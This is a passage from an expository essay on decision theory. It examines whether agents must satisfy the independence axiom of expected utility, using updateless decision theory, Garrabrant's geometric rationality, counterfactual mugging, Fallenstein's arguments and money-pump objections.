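The last row of the table shows another violation. If California is not possible, the couple prefers a lottery with a 17.5% chance of Atlanta and an 82.5% chance of Boston to either city for certain. No expected utility maximiser could have this preference, just as none could share the mother's preference for a coin toss.

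Suppose the job offer doesn't come. If the couple conditions on this, they choose Boston over Atlanta. Alice might fairly object that Bob had an 80% chance of getting what he wanted most and now gets his way again. Garrabrant's couple instead goes to Atlanta, and would turn down an offer to switch to Boston for a penny. They still count the worlds in which Bob got the job, because they judge fairness across all possible worlds together.

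### Objections to the couple's rule

Some readers replied that Bob could compensate Alice. In the example, moving from Atlanta to Boston lowers Alice's utility by 4 and raises Bob's by 5. If Bob could transfer utility to her one to one, he could give her 4.5 and both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximise the sum in that case. He chose a decision about where to spend a lifetime because nobody could easily compensate the loser.

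Another objection draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group respects any preference that all its members share, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, multiplying utilities may be a useful way to reach decisions, but we should not call the result the group's preferences. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot, since he thinks control may also need to be divided fairly among one person's different kinds of preferences. Harsanyi's theorem does not settle this, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence.

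A more technical difficulty is choosing the zero point. Adding a constant to a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it can change how products of utilities rank. If we add 10 to all of Alice's utilities, Boston beats Atlanta by 120 to 57, and "otherwise Boston" beats "otherwise Atlanta" by 144 to 135.88. The reversal disappears, although Alice's preferences over lotteries are the same. Garrabrant says that his definition is closest to Nash bargaining, in which two parties maximise the product of what each gains over having no agreement. For a couple that could separate, zero then has a natural meaning. It is harder to say what zero should be for two kinds of preference inside one person.

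Wei Dai had described a similar case on an older mailing list, in which two AIs consider merging. One wants at least 60% of the reachable universe turned into paperclips and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples, so they cannot both succeed. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A merged AI that maximised a weighted sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever goal had the higher weighted chance of success. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might agree to a fair coin toss, but only if the merged AI could rank the toss above pursuing either goal for certain.

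Geometric rationality gives this ranking. Suppose the paperclip plan would succeed 90% of the time and the staple plan 80%. If the merged AI pursues paperclips with probability q and staples otherwise, the product of the two goals' chances of success is 0.9q × 0.8(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. One reader suggested that the two AIs could toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI with the winner's goal. The new AI would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and only the agreement to toss the coin would violate independence.

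Garrabrant has said that he posted his ideas without much solid theoretical grounding. About three years later, *unpacking geometric rationality*, another writer's attempt to rebuild the model from small pieces, noted that Garrabrant had not written much about it recently. So far, the model shows that an updateless agent could have an understandable reason to violate independence, but not that every updateless agent has one.

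### Copies and vaccines

Before Garrabrant's argument, Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) suggested that independence might fail for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. For example, someone who was copied in their sleep might not know whether they are the original or the copy.

Dai thinks the independence axiom makes sense for ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world. Only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others should not affect what the agent prefers in this one. But the original and the copy both exist. What happens to one can physically affect the other, or change how much an outcome for the other is worth. In either case, the agent can't evaluate each location separately and then take a weighted average.

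In Dai's example, the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The goal is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works. Both will press the same button because they are in the same situation, so they should press C.

To see the conflict with the independence axiom, suppose exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one. Someone who is equally likely to be the original or the copy should be indifferent between A and B. To them, button C offers vaccine A with probability one half and vaccine B otherwise. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either, so they should consider C exactly as good as A or B. Yet C guarantees that either the original or the copy is immune, while A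 and B each leave both people unprotected with probability one half.

We can restore the axiom by describing outcomes for the whole world, such as "one of us gets each vaccine". If protecting at least one person has a utility of 1, button C has an expected utility of 1 and the other two have 0.5. Dai considers this answer but points out that the outcome then no longer depends on who is the original, so the probability of being the original plays no role in the decision. His example therefore challenges the use of indexical probabilities in expected utility theory more than independence for lotteries over whole worlds.

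A commenter on Dai's post argued that some apparent violations come from miscounting probabilities. In the commenter's example, you enter a room twice, and someone erases your memory in between. Each time you can press X, which pays $100 with probability p, or Y, which pays $150 with probability p but can pay only once. You cannot tell the visits apart, so you make the same choice both times.

Let p be 80%. Pressing X twice earns $160 on average, while pressing Y twice gives a 96% chance of $150, which is worth $144. Independence seems to favour Y only if we assume that Y offers an 80% chance of $150 on each visit, which would be better than X's 80% chance of $100. But there is a 50% chance that this is the second visit, and if it is, there is an 80% chance that the prize is gone. The prize is therefore still there with probability 60%, and Y pays with probability 48%. A 48% chance of $150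 is worth $72, less than the $80 that X is worth, so the axiom correctly favours X. When p is below two thirds, Y is the better choice.

This reply works when one press physically affects the other, but not for the vaccines, where nobody has miscounted and the original and the copy do not interfere with each other. Correcting the probabilities does not help there, because the value of one person's vaccine depends on which vaccine the other gets.

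### From possible worlds to updateless decision theory

In the first reply to Dai's post, Nesov argued that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. He called independence an approximation that fails once agents can study what would have happened in other worlds.

Nesov's idea of trade can be illustrated with a fair coin that decides which of two agents will exist. Each agent can produce 10 units of what it values itself, or 15 units of what the other would have valued. Each set of goals gets 5 units on average if the agent that exists serves its own goals, and 7.5 if it serves the other's. The agent that comes into existence gains nothing in its own world by helping one that never existed. But both would have wanted this trade before the toss, provided each could work out what the other would do.

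One critic in the thread replied that if possible states seem to interact, whoever set up the problem has represented them incorrectly. The critic also thought that a person who meets Omega should keep the $100, because the game is over by then. The point about representation is partly right. The options in Nesov's trade, as in counterfactual mugging, are whole policies, and an agent that maximises expected utility over policies can accept the deal without violating independence. However, such an agent can't evaluate an act in one world without considering the others.

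Nesov proposed replacing separate decisions with a single choice of a global strategy. An agent that cannot tell two situations apart must do the same thing in both, so indexical uncertainty limits which strategies are available. He wrote that the agent should compare strategies by expected utility "or some other order to that effect", so he did not commit himself to the independence axiom.

Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later. In a March 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he recalled that the theory came partly from asking what happens when an agent drops independence, and that the discussion with Nesov had informed it.

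The first version of this view, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats each possible world as a program and gives the agent a utility function over lists of how every program runs. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, it can split this function into a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run. Otherwise it keeps the function over whole lists. With such a function, the mother could assign her highest utility to the list "Ben on heads, Abbie on tails", even though she would rather give the treat to Ben on tails if Abbie were to get it on heads.

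In that version, the agent needs expected utility only because it is uncertain about mathematics and so cannot be sure which list its choice will produce. Dai called this use of expected utility a temporary placeholder, and in 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open. He suggested that this explains why a theory that gives so little support to expected utility relies on it, which had puzzled Garrabrant. Later descriptions are less cautious. The wiki entry *updateless decision theory* defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior beliefs.

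## The view that an agent can refuse to update and still maximise expected utility

Most descriptions of updateless decision theory keep expected utility and change only the standpoint from which the agent applies it. That standpoint is the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before any observation. McAllister writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of a history E of the world if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. An observation tells the agent which line of its policy to carry out, but never changes M. By contrast, as the wiki entry *updateless decision theory* notes, causal and evidential decision theory pick the best action according to the agent's current beliefs.

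Researchers still study agents that refuse to update and maximise expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which expected utility maximisers "tile", or keep their properties over time. They study several versions of updateless decision theory. If results of this kind hold up, an agent could be reflectively stable without giving up its utility function.

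### When refusing to update changes nothing

In many situations, an updateless agent that maximises expected utility acts exactly as a conditioning agent would. The walker with the umbrella, for example, values being dry without it at 10, being dry with it at 5 and being wet at 0. Suppose a forecast predicts rain on 60% of days, and it rains on 90% of those days. It predicts dry weather on the other 40%, and it rains on 15% of those. The overall chance of rain is still 60%, but the walker now has four policies.

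| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 |
| Never take it | 4 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 6.4 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 2.6 |

The third policy is best. A walker who conditions on the forecast would choose the same actions. After a forecast of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, less than the 5 from taking it. After a dry forecast, leaving it is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, more than the 5 from taking it.

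The match holds in general under three assumptions. The agent makes exactly one of several possible observations, and π(e) is what policy π does after observation e.

1. The probability of each observation, P(e), does not depend on the policy.
2. After e, the outcome depends only on what the policy does after e. The probability of outcome o is then P(o | e, π(e)).
3. The agent can combine any act after one observation with any act after another.

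We can now group the expected utility of a policy by observation:

EU(π) = Σₑ P(e) × [Σₒ P(o | e, π(e)) u(o)].

The part in square brackets is the expected utility of the act π(e) under conditioned probabilities. Each π(e) appears in only one term of the sum, so changing what the policy does after one observation doesn't affect the other terms. The total is therefore maximised exactly when the bracket is maximised for every observation with positive probability. A conditioning agent maximises the bracket for whichever observation it makes, so the two agents have the same best policies. They can differ only in how they break ties and in what they do after observations with zero prior probability.

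This proof does not rely on decision-tree separability, because the worlds that the agent has ruled out still count, but their contributions cancel out. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) instead starts from the premise that one should maximise "evidentially-truncated" expected utility, which leaves out the worlds that the evidence excludes. For an updateless agent, leaving them out is only a shortcut, which works when the three assumptions hold.

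### How counterfactual mugging breaks the match

Omega's game violates the second assumption, because what the agent gets on heads depends on what its policy does on tails. If utility is linear in money, the policies compare as follows:

EU(pay) = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

The decision to pay on tails appears in both terms of the first sum. Someone who conditions on tails considers only the second term, in which paying loses $100. The result doesn't depend much on utility being linear in money. A person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth should adopt the policy of paying if they own more than about $101.

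Refusing to update does not violate the independence axiom here. Suppose Omega plays the game only with probability p, and otherwise the agent gets some prize C regardless of its policy. The expected value of paying is then p × $4,950 higher than that of refusing to pay, so paying is the better policy for every C and every p above zero.

An updateless agent will not always pay, however. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability q to meeting No-mega and the rest to meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth q × $10,000. Using the same kind of calculation as before, the agent pays only if q is below about 33%.

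Forgetting can also break the match. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver comes to two identical exits in turn and cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the policy is worth 4c(1 − c) + c², which is highest when c is two thirds. The driver's choice at one exit affects the value of making the same choice at the other.

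The driver, like the mother, strictly prefers to randomise, but the driver's preference is consistent with independence. Randomising separately at each exit adds a better prize to the lottery, leaving at the second turning, which neither "always leave" nor "always continue" can produce. The mother's coin toss only mixes the two outcomes she could have had for certain.

### Dependence in the world and dependence in the preferences

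An agent evaluates a policy in two steps. It first works out which lottery the policy leads to, given how the world responds, and then ranks that lottery against others. Branches can depend on each other at either step.

Omega's prediction connects them at the first step, and the mother's concern for fairness connects them at the second. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms restrict only the second step.

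We can tell the two kinds of dependence apart by removing the prediction. If Omega would give the agent $10,000 on heads whatever the agent does on tails, an updateless expected utility maximiser keeps its $100. The mother's problem involves no prediction, yet an updateless mother still gives the treat to Abbie.

An agent can update or not, and can satisfy independence or not, which gives four kinds of agent. All four prefer more money to less, and would rather give a treat to Ben for certain than to Abbie for certain. The two that violate independence also share the mother's preference for an even chance.

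| Agent | Omega asks for $100 | The mother's coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, satisfies independence | Refuses | Gives the treat to Ben, as planned |
| Conditions, violates independence | Refuses | Gives it to Ben, having planned to give it to Abbie |
| Updateless, satisfies independence | Pays | Gives it to Ben, as planned |
| Updateless, violates independence | Pays, if it ranks the lottery from paying higher | Gives it to Abbie, as planned |

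Garrabrant's criticism gives an agent in either of the first two rows a reason to stop updating. An agent in the first row can move to the third and keep its utility function. Deciding between the third and fourth rows requires an argument about how to rank whole policies.

### Fallenstein's argument for independence

Benja Fallenstein offered such an argument in 2012, in an essay that *On The Independence Axiom* considers the most rigorous defence of expected utility on the forum LessWrong. She imagines a "genie", a powerful AI that acts for you. It can survey every possible lookup table, meaning every plan for what to do in every situation, and you have to write the formula it uses to rank them. Because an outcome includes everything that matters to you, you must be indifferent between two plans that give the same outcomes the same probabilities.

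She argues for independence with a bet. Omega will toss a coin next Saturday and asks you to bet on it now. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it cancels the game and will probably send you a book. If Omega is still around, you would rather have bet on heads, and if it has left, your bet makes no difference. So you should bet on heads, and you can decide this without knowing how much you would like the book.

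Fallenstein compares this reasoning with conservation of expected evidence, the rule that you cannot expect new evidence to push your beliefs in a particular direction. If every possible result of an experiment would make a hypothesis seem more likely, you should already consider it more likely. She holds that independence is the same rule applied to plans. If one result would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive.

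The rule about evidence is a theorem of probability. For a hypothesis H and a possible result e,

P(H) = P(e) P(H | e) + P(not e) P(H | not e).

The present probability is an average of the two later ones, so it must lie between them. But the value of a plan has to be such an average only if the agent's preferences are already linear in probability, which is what the independence axiom is supposed to establish.

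The comparison works for the mother if she conditions on the coin toss, but fails if she is updateless. She ranks a fair toss above giving the treat to either child for certain. If she conditions, she knows in advance that the plan to toss will become less attractive however the coin lands. That looks like a fault, much like expecting every piece of evidence to lower your confidence. If she is updateless, she goes on judging the plan from before the toss, so neither result makes it more or less attractive. She then obeys Fallenstein's rule trivially, because a violation would require her to evaluate the plan on tails alone, which she doesn't do.

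The comparison therefore assumes that the agent judges each branch by itself once a result comes in. It gives agents that condition on the result a good reason to satisfy independence, but it doesn't apply to the agents Garrabrant had in mind.

*On The Independence Axiom* concedes more to Fallenstein than it needs to. It calls the axiom "very nearly trivially true" for her genie, which makes a single choice from outside time, and objects only that real agents are not like the genie. It also groups updateless decision theory with those real agents. But a genie that chooses a complete plan before any observation is an updateless agent. It could rank plans by the product of two expected utilities, as Garrabrant's couple does, as easily as by a weighted sum. Choosing once, outside time, prevents the genie from abandoning its plan later but doesn't force its ranking to be linear.

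Fallenstein's second argument does not depend on updating. A parent has one old car to give to one of two children and prefers to toss a coin. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher say which child behaved better, if the parent thinks each answer equally likely. If not, the parent cares about something other than the probabilities of the outcomes, and should have objected before independence came up. More generally, she thinks it makes no sense to aim for a probability, because the world will contain a child with a car, but "each child had a 50% chance" is not a fact about the world that anyone can bring about.

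This is a better challenge to the mother than the comparison with evidence, because many people who like the coin toss would not accept the teacher. Garrabrant's couple can answer the first part, since they treat the chance of a job offer in California exactly as they would treat a coin toss with the same odds. The second part is harder to settle, because someone who cares how people fare across all possible worlds will deny that only facts about the actual world matter, and Fallenstein's argument gives them no independent reason to change their mind.

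### A fixed prior and a single choice

In the discussion of Garrabrant's answer, Eric Chen built on Nesov's objection that an updateless agent makes only one choice. Chen pointed out that the agent's prior fixes the probabilities, so its choice of policy only determines which outcome goes with each probability. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function requires coherent preferences between lotteries with different probabilities. An updateless agent need not have these preferences, and different updateless agents would simply like different lotteries best.

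Schwarz raises a related doubt about arguments for expected utility that use decision trees. Some of the lotteries in these arguments may be impossible, and we have no good reason to think anyone has preferences about them. An agent without such preferences technically violates the axioms, but this need never lead it to choose badly.

Fallenstein anticipated part of this. She grants that a perfect reasoner could write down its whole lookup table and would then face only one choice, but she argues that real agents need general principles because they have limited computing power and cannot foresee every situation. She also assumes that you can never rule out your AI facing a choice involving any given A, B, C and p. This is a good reason to have a rule that covers every lottery, but not yet a reason to prefer one that satisfies independence, because "maximise the product of two expected utilities"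 also covers every lottery.

An agent can violate independence without changing its probabilities, so the axiom still constrains an agent with a fixed prior. In the 2009 discussion of Dai's post on indexical uncertainty, Nesov considered two players with three options each. Their situation can be described with nine values, one for each pair of options, or with six, three for each player, where the agent adds the two that apply. Nesov noted that six values may not be enough when the decisions depend on each other. The same holds for decisions in two branches of a coin toss.

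Suppose the mother chooses on both heads and tails, and can give the treat to Abbie, Ben or neither. She values a treat for Abbie at 2 and a treat for Ben at 3, and adds 2 if one child gets the treat on heads and the other gets it on tails.

| | Abbie on tails | Ben on tails | Neither on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbie on heads | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben on heads | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither on heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |

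Only the bonus for fairness prevents six separate values from reproducing the whole table. If the entries were sums of such values, switching the treat from Ben to Abbie on tails would change the value by the same amount in every row. Instead, the switch raises the value by 1 if Ben gets the treat on heads, and lowers it by 3 or by 1 in the other two rows. The mother therefore violates independence, even though the probability of heads is always one half.

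Chen's point still has some force, because the mother makes only one choice. If she picks "Ben on heads, Abbie on tails", which scores 7, an observer who saw only that choice could explain it with six values by supposing that a treat for Abbie is worth more to the mother on tails than on heads. Expected utility theory rules this out if outcomes record only who gets the treat, but allows it if they also record how the coin landed. A single choice therefore cannot show that she violates the axiom unless we already know what she counts as an outcome. Her full ranking of the nine policies can show it, if we grant that all nine entries describe real preferences.

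Dai suggested in reply to Nesov that we can speak of the probability of an observation only because the six-value description can be split into probabilities and utilities. Nesov saw no natural way to split the nine joint values like this. An agent that gives up independence across branches may therefore lose more than its utility function, because we may no longer be able to infer from its choices how likely it thinks each branch is. The mother has a definite probability for heads only because her problem starts with a fair coin.

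### Whole trajectories and the ergodicity dispute

*On The Independence Axiom* uses ergodicity economics to give a working example of an agent that judges complete plans and violates the axiom. Ole Peters and his collaborators developed this approach, in which a person evaluates a gamble by how fast their own wealth would grow if they kept taking it. The usual expected value instead averages over many people who each take the gamble.

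One example from the discussion is a fair coin that raises your wealth by 50% on a win and cuts it by 40% on a loss. If you start with $100,000 and stake everything in each of ten rounds, you will have about $162,900 on average, but a few very lucky runs account for most of that average. The typical result is five wins and five losses, which leaves you with about $59,000. Staking only a quarter of your wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth.

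The essay argues that such a person evaluates the entire sequence of bets as one object, while independence requires them to evaluate its branches separately. One commenter answered that an expected utility maximiser would follow the same strategy if their utility were the logarithm of final wealth, which is correct for this gamble. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of the starting amount plus one term for each round, so the person can judge the whole trajectory and still satisfy independence. A second commenter added that any dynamically consistent agent sticks to a plan for the whole tree. To show a violation of independence, the essay would need a case in which the agent keeps to the plan even though re-evaluating the options partway through would favour leaving it.

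The essay's author replied that the logarithm is correct only when gains multiply. When each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum, ergodicity economics evaluates money linearly, however large the bet is compared with the person's wealth. The preference between A and B could then depend on whether the common part C multiplies wealth or adds to it.

Suppose A leaves you with $1,000 for certain and B gives you an even chance of $1,600 or $500. If you evaluate money linearly, you prefer B, which is worth $1,050 on average. If you evaluate it logarithmically, you prefer A, because B is worth only as much as a sure $894. An agent that switched between the two methods according to C would violate independence, but the switch would cause the violation. An agent that used the same method for every lottery would satisfy the axiom, however long the trajectories it considered.

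It is also unclear whether the switching agent has a complete ranking. A critic in the thread objected that no single transformation of wealth suits both kinds of process, so the theory cannot compare a lottery of one kind with a lottery of the other. The author proposed using a different transformation for each, but this measures one lottery in dollars per round and the other in percentage growth per round, which have no common scale. Another reader asked what the agent should do if it doesn't yet know whether its future bets will add or multiply. The independence axiom is about mixtures of this sort, so we can't check the theory against it until we know how the theory ranks them.

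The author also explained that the agent's preferences concern final wealth together with the process that produces it. If so, two lotteries with the same final sums may not be the same lottery, and anyone alleging a reversal would be comparing different things. In a later comment, the author accepted that an updateless agent could satisfy independence in its preferences over policies, and that apparent violations at single choices could come from looking at one part of a policy in isolation. The author considered it an open question whether ergodicity economics violates the axiom for whole trajectories.

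## Whether an agent without independence can be made to lose for certain

An agent that violates independence can avoid every money pump it foresees, as long as it ranks whole policies, carries out the one it ranks highest, and always ranks a lottery higher when every outcome in it improves. Some valuations don't meet the last condition, and on a strict reading, neither do the preferences of the mother with one treat or Garrabrant's couple.

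### Choosing once and not ranking again

Suppose the agent has a valuation V that gives each lottery a number. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) describes how such an agent can solve any decision tree.

1. List every policy available in the tree.
2. Work out the lottery that each policy leads to.
3. Choose the policy whose lottery has the highest value of V.
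4. Follow that policy throughout the tree.

The agent uses V only in step 3. After an observation, it does what its policy prescribes without ranking the remaining options again.

Suppose V satisfies dominance, meaning that replacing the outcome in every state with a better one always raises V. Then this agent never picks a policy that is worse in every state than another available one. Let f and g be available policies, with g's outcome better than f's in every state. The agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states, so the lottery from g is the lottery from f with every outcome improved, and V(g) > V(f). Step 3 picks a policy with the highest value, so the agent does not pick f.

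The proof requires that g be on the list in step 1 and that the agent carry out step 4. It does not use independence or depend on how the agent would rank its options after an observation.

### Valuations that fail the test

One way to accommodate Allais's choices is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) and add up the utilities multiplied by their weights, but this violates dominance. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, finds the method natural at first sight but questionable on reflection. Suppose w(p) is p² and utility is measured in dollars. A sure $100 has a value of 100, while a fair toss between $101 and $102 has a value of 0.25 × 101 + 0.25 × 102 = 50.75. The method ranks the toss lower, although both its prizes are higher, because its weights add up to only 0.5, compared with 1 for the sure $100.

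Valuing a gamble by its mean minus its variance has a similar fault. A sure $1 scores 1, while a fair coin toss between $2 and $12 has a mean of 7 and a variance of 25, so it scores −18 even though it always pays more than $1.

Wakker recommends a method that economists call anticipated or rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, give a version by the economist Menahem Yaari. With utilities in place of his sums of money, a lottery with two prizes has the value

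V = g(p) u(worse prize) + (1 − g(p)) u(better prize),

where p is the probability of the worse prize and g is an increasing function from 0 to 1. The weights always add up to one, so improving both prizes raises V. If g(p) is greater than p, the worse prize gets extra weight.

An agent with this valuation can have the preferences used in the independence money pump. It prefers $1M for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3M, but a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M. Let $0, $1M and $3M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let g(1/3) = 0.5, g(1/2) = 0.6 and g(2/3) = 0.7. The sure $1M is worth 1 and the 1/2 chance of $3M is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The 1/3 chance of $3M is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the 2/3 chance of $1M is worth 0.5. So the agent violates independence but satisfies dominance.

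The mother is a harder case. Suppose she can either give a treat to Ben on heads and Abbie on tails, or give Ben a very slightly bigger treat however the coin lands. She would rather give Ben the bigger treat for certain than give either child the ordinary one for certain, so by her own ranking of outcomes the second plan is better on both heads and tails. If the difference in size is small enough, she still chooses the first. Any agent that strictly prefers a coin toss between two prizes to getting either prize for certain will make a choice like this, as long as tiny improvements in a prize don't abruptly change its preferences.

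Garrabrant's couple also fails. In the illustrative numbers for Alice and Bob, "80% California, otherwise Atlanta" scored 49.88 and "80% California, otherwise Boston" scored 48. Making California better by 0.1 for each of them in the second plan would raise its score to 49.17, still below the first plan's, even though the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta and the better California to the ordinary one.

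Whether this counts as a loss depends on how we judge outcomes. The couple will never choose a plan that is worse for both Alice and Bob in every state, because it would lower both expected utilities and therefore their product. If both prefer keeping a penny to losing it, no trader can take a penny from them in every state while leaving everything else unchanged. The same is true of the mother if she dislikes losing money. Someone who thinks that only the actual outcome matters will still say that she gives up a better result for certain. The mother would reply that she values how the treat is shared across both branches, which the outcomes don't record. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate about dynamic inconsistency has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, though similar considerations apply to fairness.

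The rank-dependent agent does not need this defence. It ranks all lotteries completely and transitively, carries out the policy it ranks highest, and never chooses a plan that is worse in every state than another available plan, by its own ranking of outcomes.

### The pump and the penny

In the independence money pump, the agent holds a ticket that pays $3M if a die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a coin then lands heads. The rank-dependent agent values its three policies as follows.

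| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Decline to pay, then keep the ticket | 0.6 |
| Pay the trader $1,000 to go away | Just under 0.6 |
| Decline to pay, then swap the ticket for $1M | 0.5 |

The agent declines to pay. If the die lands on 1 to 4, it also refuses the swap, although it would take $1M over a 1/2 chance of $3M if that were its only choice. The trader earns nothing. The agent gets $3M on heads and nothing on tails, instead of the $1M the swap would have brought.

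The money pump for the Allais preferences fails in the same way. An agent that accepts whichever replacement the trader offers ends up with the same odds as its original contract gave, but with $2,000 less in every outcome, so refusing every offer always has a higher value.

For the same reason, the couple refuses to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they foresaw the offer, they compared "California, otherwise Boston less a penny", which scores slightly under 48, with "California, otherwise Atlanta", which scores 49.88. A couple that conditioned would plan on Atlanta and then pay the penny to switch, which is never better, and sometimes a penny worse, than planning on Boston from the start.

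### Machina's conditional preferences

A policy chooser does not need any preferences after an observation, but we can give it some that agree with its policy. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed the best-known construction. Let p be the original probability of the branch that the agent is now on, and let C be the lottery it would have faced otherwise. The agent ranks its remaining options Z by

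V(Z given C) = V(Z with probability p, otherwise C).

The agent keeps using its original valuation, V, and holds the unrealised branches, C, fixed. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito explains that Machina regards the risk on those branches as consumed rather than irrelevant. If V is an expected utility, C cancels out of every comparison and the agent chooses as if it had conditioned.

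Lotito uses an example from Howard Raiffa. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 you say whether, if you drew a white ball, you would take $1M for sure or a 10/11 chance of $5M. At 9.00 you draw, and an orange ball pays a prize Q. At 9.05, if the ball was white, you choose. Raiffa asks whether your choice should depend on Q. For someone with the Allais preferences who follows Machina's formula, it does. If orange would have paid $1M, taking the sure $1M guarantees them $1M whatever ball they draw, and they take it. If orange would have paid nothing, they take the gamble. In both cases, they choose at 9.05 what they said at 8.55 they would choose.

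The formula also covers a protest that Wakker discusses in the mother's case. After Ben loses the toss, he asks for a second one. If his mother agreed, his chance of the treat, as judged before the first toss, would be 75%. She prefers an even chance, so she refuses.

In Raiffa's example, the agent had nothing to decide on the unrealised branch, and in Wakker's version of the mother's case, she had already announced that Ben would get the treat on that branch. Wakker asks which C to use when the choice on that branch is still open. In his example, a fair coin determines which of two choices the agent faces. On heads, the options are X (an even chance of $112), Y (an even chance of $100) and Z (a sure $40). On tails, they are A (an even chance of $100) and B (a sure $40). A rank-dependent valuation with weights estimated from experiments gives these values.

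| | A on tails | B on tails |
|---|---|---|
| X on heads | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y on heads | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z on heads | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best policy is X on heads and A on tails. Now suppose the coin lands heads and X is not available. If the agent holds tails fixed at A, it prefers Y to Z. If it instead pairs each option with whatever would have gone best with it on tails, it prefers Z, because Z with B scores 25.7. Wakker calls the first method committed updating and the second strategic updating. He defends the second, for which the formula is

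V(R) = max over C of V(R on heads, C on tails).

His reason is that A was part of the plan only because of X, and the value of Z should not depend on an option that is no longer available. He also proves that an agent who updates strategically always chooses what the best original policy prescribes.

His argument works if the agent knew from the start that X would be missing. If it found out only after the coin landed heads, it would have gone ahead with A on tails. The lottery it really faced was then Z with A, and Y is better.

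### Offers the agent did not foresee

The dominance proof covers only policies on the agent's list, so it does not cover an offer the agent never thought of. Defenders of independence cannot call a loss from such an offer a money pump, because Gustafsson's argument also assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill 2013) argues that such a loss is not dynamic inconsistency either, because consistency concerns the contingencies that the decision maker envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects.

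But real agents do meet surprises. They can respond by using Machina's formula, accepting an offer only if it raises V for the whole policy with the other branches held fixed. If losing money on one branch always lowers V, a series of surprises on that branch cannot leave the agent with its original policy minus some money, because every trade it accepts raises V.

However, responses to surprises on different branches can each look like an improvement and together leave the agent worse off. The mother from the table of nine policies valued "Ben either way" at 6, "Abbie either way" at 4 and one child on each branch at 7. Suppose she thinks Abbie is away, so she plans to give Ben the treat however the coin lands. After the toss, a neighbour unexpectedly offers to take the treat to Abbie for a penny. If the coin landed heads, the mother holds tails fixed at Ben and pays because the change raises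 the value from 6 to nearly 7. If it landed tails, she reasons the same way about heads. She therefore pays in both cases and ends up with "Abbie either way, less a penny", which she values at slightly under 4, although her original plan was worth 6.

An expected utility maximiser cannot lose in this way, because an offer that improves one branch improves the whole policy by an amount that doesn't depend on the other branches. This is an advantage of independence, but a smaller one than the money pump argument was meant to show.

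Garrabrant suggests that an agent facing a surprise should do what it would have planned if it had considered the possibility in advance. The mother would then realise that the neighbour would have come on the other branch too, so she would accept on only one branch. This avoids the certain loss, but it requires her to guess what someone would have offered in a world she has ruled out. She also needs a rule for choosing the branch, since accepting only on heads is as good as accepting only on tails.

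### Resolute and sophisticated choice

The policy chooser sticks to its plan even where it would otherwise prefer something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen advocates this approach, which is called resolute choice. Lotito regards it as substantially the same model as Machina's, but formalized differently. The main alternative is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will want at each later point, rules out every plan it would abandon, and picks the best of the rest.

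Hammond's example of a potential addict shows how the two differ. The person would most like to take a drug for a while and stop before it does harm, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to go on. A myopic person ignores this change, starts, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees it and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned.

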